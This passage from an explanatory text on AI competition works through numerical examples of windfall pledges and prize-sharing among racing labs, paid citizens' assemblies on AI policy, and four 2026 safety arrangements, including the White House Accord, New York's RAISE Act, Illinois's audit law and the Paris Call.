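Take five teams that know everyone's skill and consider defeat as bad as disaster. As before, the best possible team could take every precaution and still beat the worst. If each team values a donated dollar at 80 cents, the formulas give these results, where 1 is the value of winning the whole prize and 0 is a disaster:

| Share of the prize pledged | Chance of disaster | Each team's average result |
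|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 0.07 |
| 50% | 49% | 0.26 |
| 90% | 14% | 0.64 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.80 |

The teams do better when they promise to give the prize away, because they are no longer tempted to race in a way that would destroy it. Bova and colleagues also find that joining in this promise brings the greatest benefit when the competition is most dangerous.

But the result depends on the teams' generosity. If v is zero, the fraction is 1 for any pledge short of the whole prize, so the clause doesn't change how carefully they work. Winning becomes less valuable, but so does everything else that a disaster would destroy. A donation restrains a purely selfish company only if its owners benefit from the donation even when the company loses.

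The companies could instead share the prize among themselves. If the three racing labs in Gan's model split half the prize equally, each would still have the same expected value, but a month's delay would cost it about $30 billion instead of $55 billion. At the same racing speed, the risk reduction needed to justify the delay would fall from 8.25 to 4.5 percent. Selfish labs could agree to this, though it looks much like the kind of deal that competition law forbids, and it would give the public none of the money.

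Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause take effect only once every competitor has signed. This prevents any company from leaving the sacrifice to the others, but it also gives the leader a veto. In the example with a 50 percent pledge, a team more than 0.9 ahead in skill would do better by refusing. A team would have that large a lead about 5 percent of the time with five teams and about 30 percent with two. The best time to sign is therefore before anyone knows who is ahead.

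The main objection is that the winner might not pay. O'Keefe and colleagues themselves worried that a company with such profits might be powerful enough to obstruct the courts. If rivals expect the winner not to pay, the promise won't slow them down.

### Paying people to study the question

Nora, the voter in the last section, had no selfish reason to study AI policy because her vote almost never decides an election. A *citizens' assembly* gives a small group of ordinary people, usually chosen by lot, the time to study a question and make a recommendation.

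Suppose Nora is one of 101 members. If the others are evenly divided and she can't predict them, her vote decides the result about 8 percent of the time. Suppose also that the recommendation has a 1-in-100 chance of determining government policy. An hour of study that makes her 10 percentage points more likely to choose the better policy is then worth

0.1 × 0.08 × 0.01 × $100,000 = $8

to her, instead of a tenth of a cent. She values her time at $30 an hour, so a fee of $22 an hour would make studying worth her while. Paying all the members $30 an hour for 40 hours would cost about $120,000, and staff and experts would cost more.

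In 2023 Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab and Meta tried this with more than 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, who discussed how AI chatbots should behave. They met online in small groups and questioned experts. In all four countries, the share who thought AI was having a good effect was larger afterwards. Informed people may therefore want less caution than worried people do, at least about chatbots.

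The same year, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, in an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. About half of the ideas in the public's list matched the principles Anthropic had written, and the public put more emphasis on objectivity and impartiality. A model trained on the public's list showed less social bias in tests than one trained on Anthropic's, and was about as good at language and mathematics. The participants voted online without studying the subject together, so the process was closer to a poll than to an assembly. Still, the experiment showed that a company can train a model on goals that other people chose.

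The main objection is that the organisers decide what to ask and whether to listen. Neither project asked the participants whether the company should build a more powerful system. In the dry country with the AI water system, an assembly that included people from the hill villages would be much more likely than the orchard owners to ask whether the ministry's goal was fair. The ministry could still ignore the answer, unless the law required it to respond before switching the system on.

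### Four real arrangements

Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and note that most such measures are still voluntary. Since then, the federal government, several states and a group of countries have gone further.

The White House Accord of September 2026 sets out four layers of control, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Each company should monitor its models, have an internal team check that monitoring, hire an outside auditor and give an independent board committee the job of fixing any problems found. The companies have until 31 December to form the team and hire the auditor. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) adds that the companies set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. A company that misses the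 dates faces no penalty, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026).

This mainly addresses ignorance inside the companies. An executive who wants to believe that his company is the careful one will find it harder after an auditor has told his board otherwise. However, the company chooses and pays the auditor, and the report goes to its own board, so its rivals learn little. The Accord also does not slow the race, which is why it did little in Gan's model unless the audits led to more safety research. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

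*Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the White House task force has commissioned a study of AI risks and asked an official to set up a way to report incidents. The public may learn more about AI risks from these steps.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers explains in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish safety frameworks and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. Rivals, customers and voters will learn things that companies could have kept quiet. But the fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, while a month's delay cost a racing lab $55 billion in Gan's model. If a report would seriously delay a company's work, the company might prefer to pay the fine.

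Illinois has gone further on verification. Its July 2026 law is the first in any state to require yearly independent audits of large AI developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Because the audits are compulsory, a careful company isn't put at a disadvantage by being the only one to pay for them. But they don't begin until 2028, and in the scenario behind Gan's model, the entire dangerous period lasts 18 months.

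In the Paris Call of November 2026, six governments, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. These alerts are a public good, since one company can learn from another's accident. But The Next Web reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that the text has no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign. Safety may depend on the least careful developer, which may well be outside the agreement.

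| Arrangement | Fault it mainly addresses | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Ignorance inside companies | The pace of the race, and rivals' doubts about each other |
| RAISE Act | Ignorance outside companies | Any danger that a company reports but doesn't fix |
| Illinois audit law | Fear of being the only company to pay for audits | The pace of the race, and anything that happens before 2028 |
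| Paris Call | Free riding on what others learn from accidents | Every developer and country that didn't sign |

None of the four reduces the prize for winning, makes a company pay for the risk it imposes on outsiders, or raises money for safety research. They could make those remedies easier to introduce later, because an insurer or a tax office would need the same audits and incident reports to set its charges.
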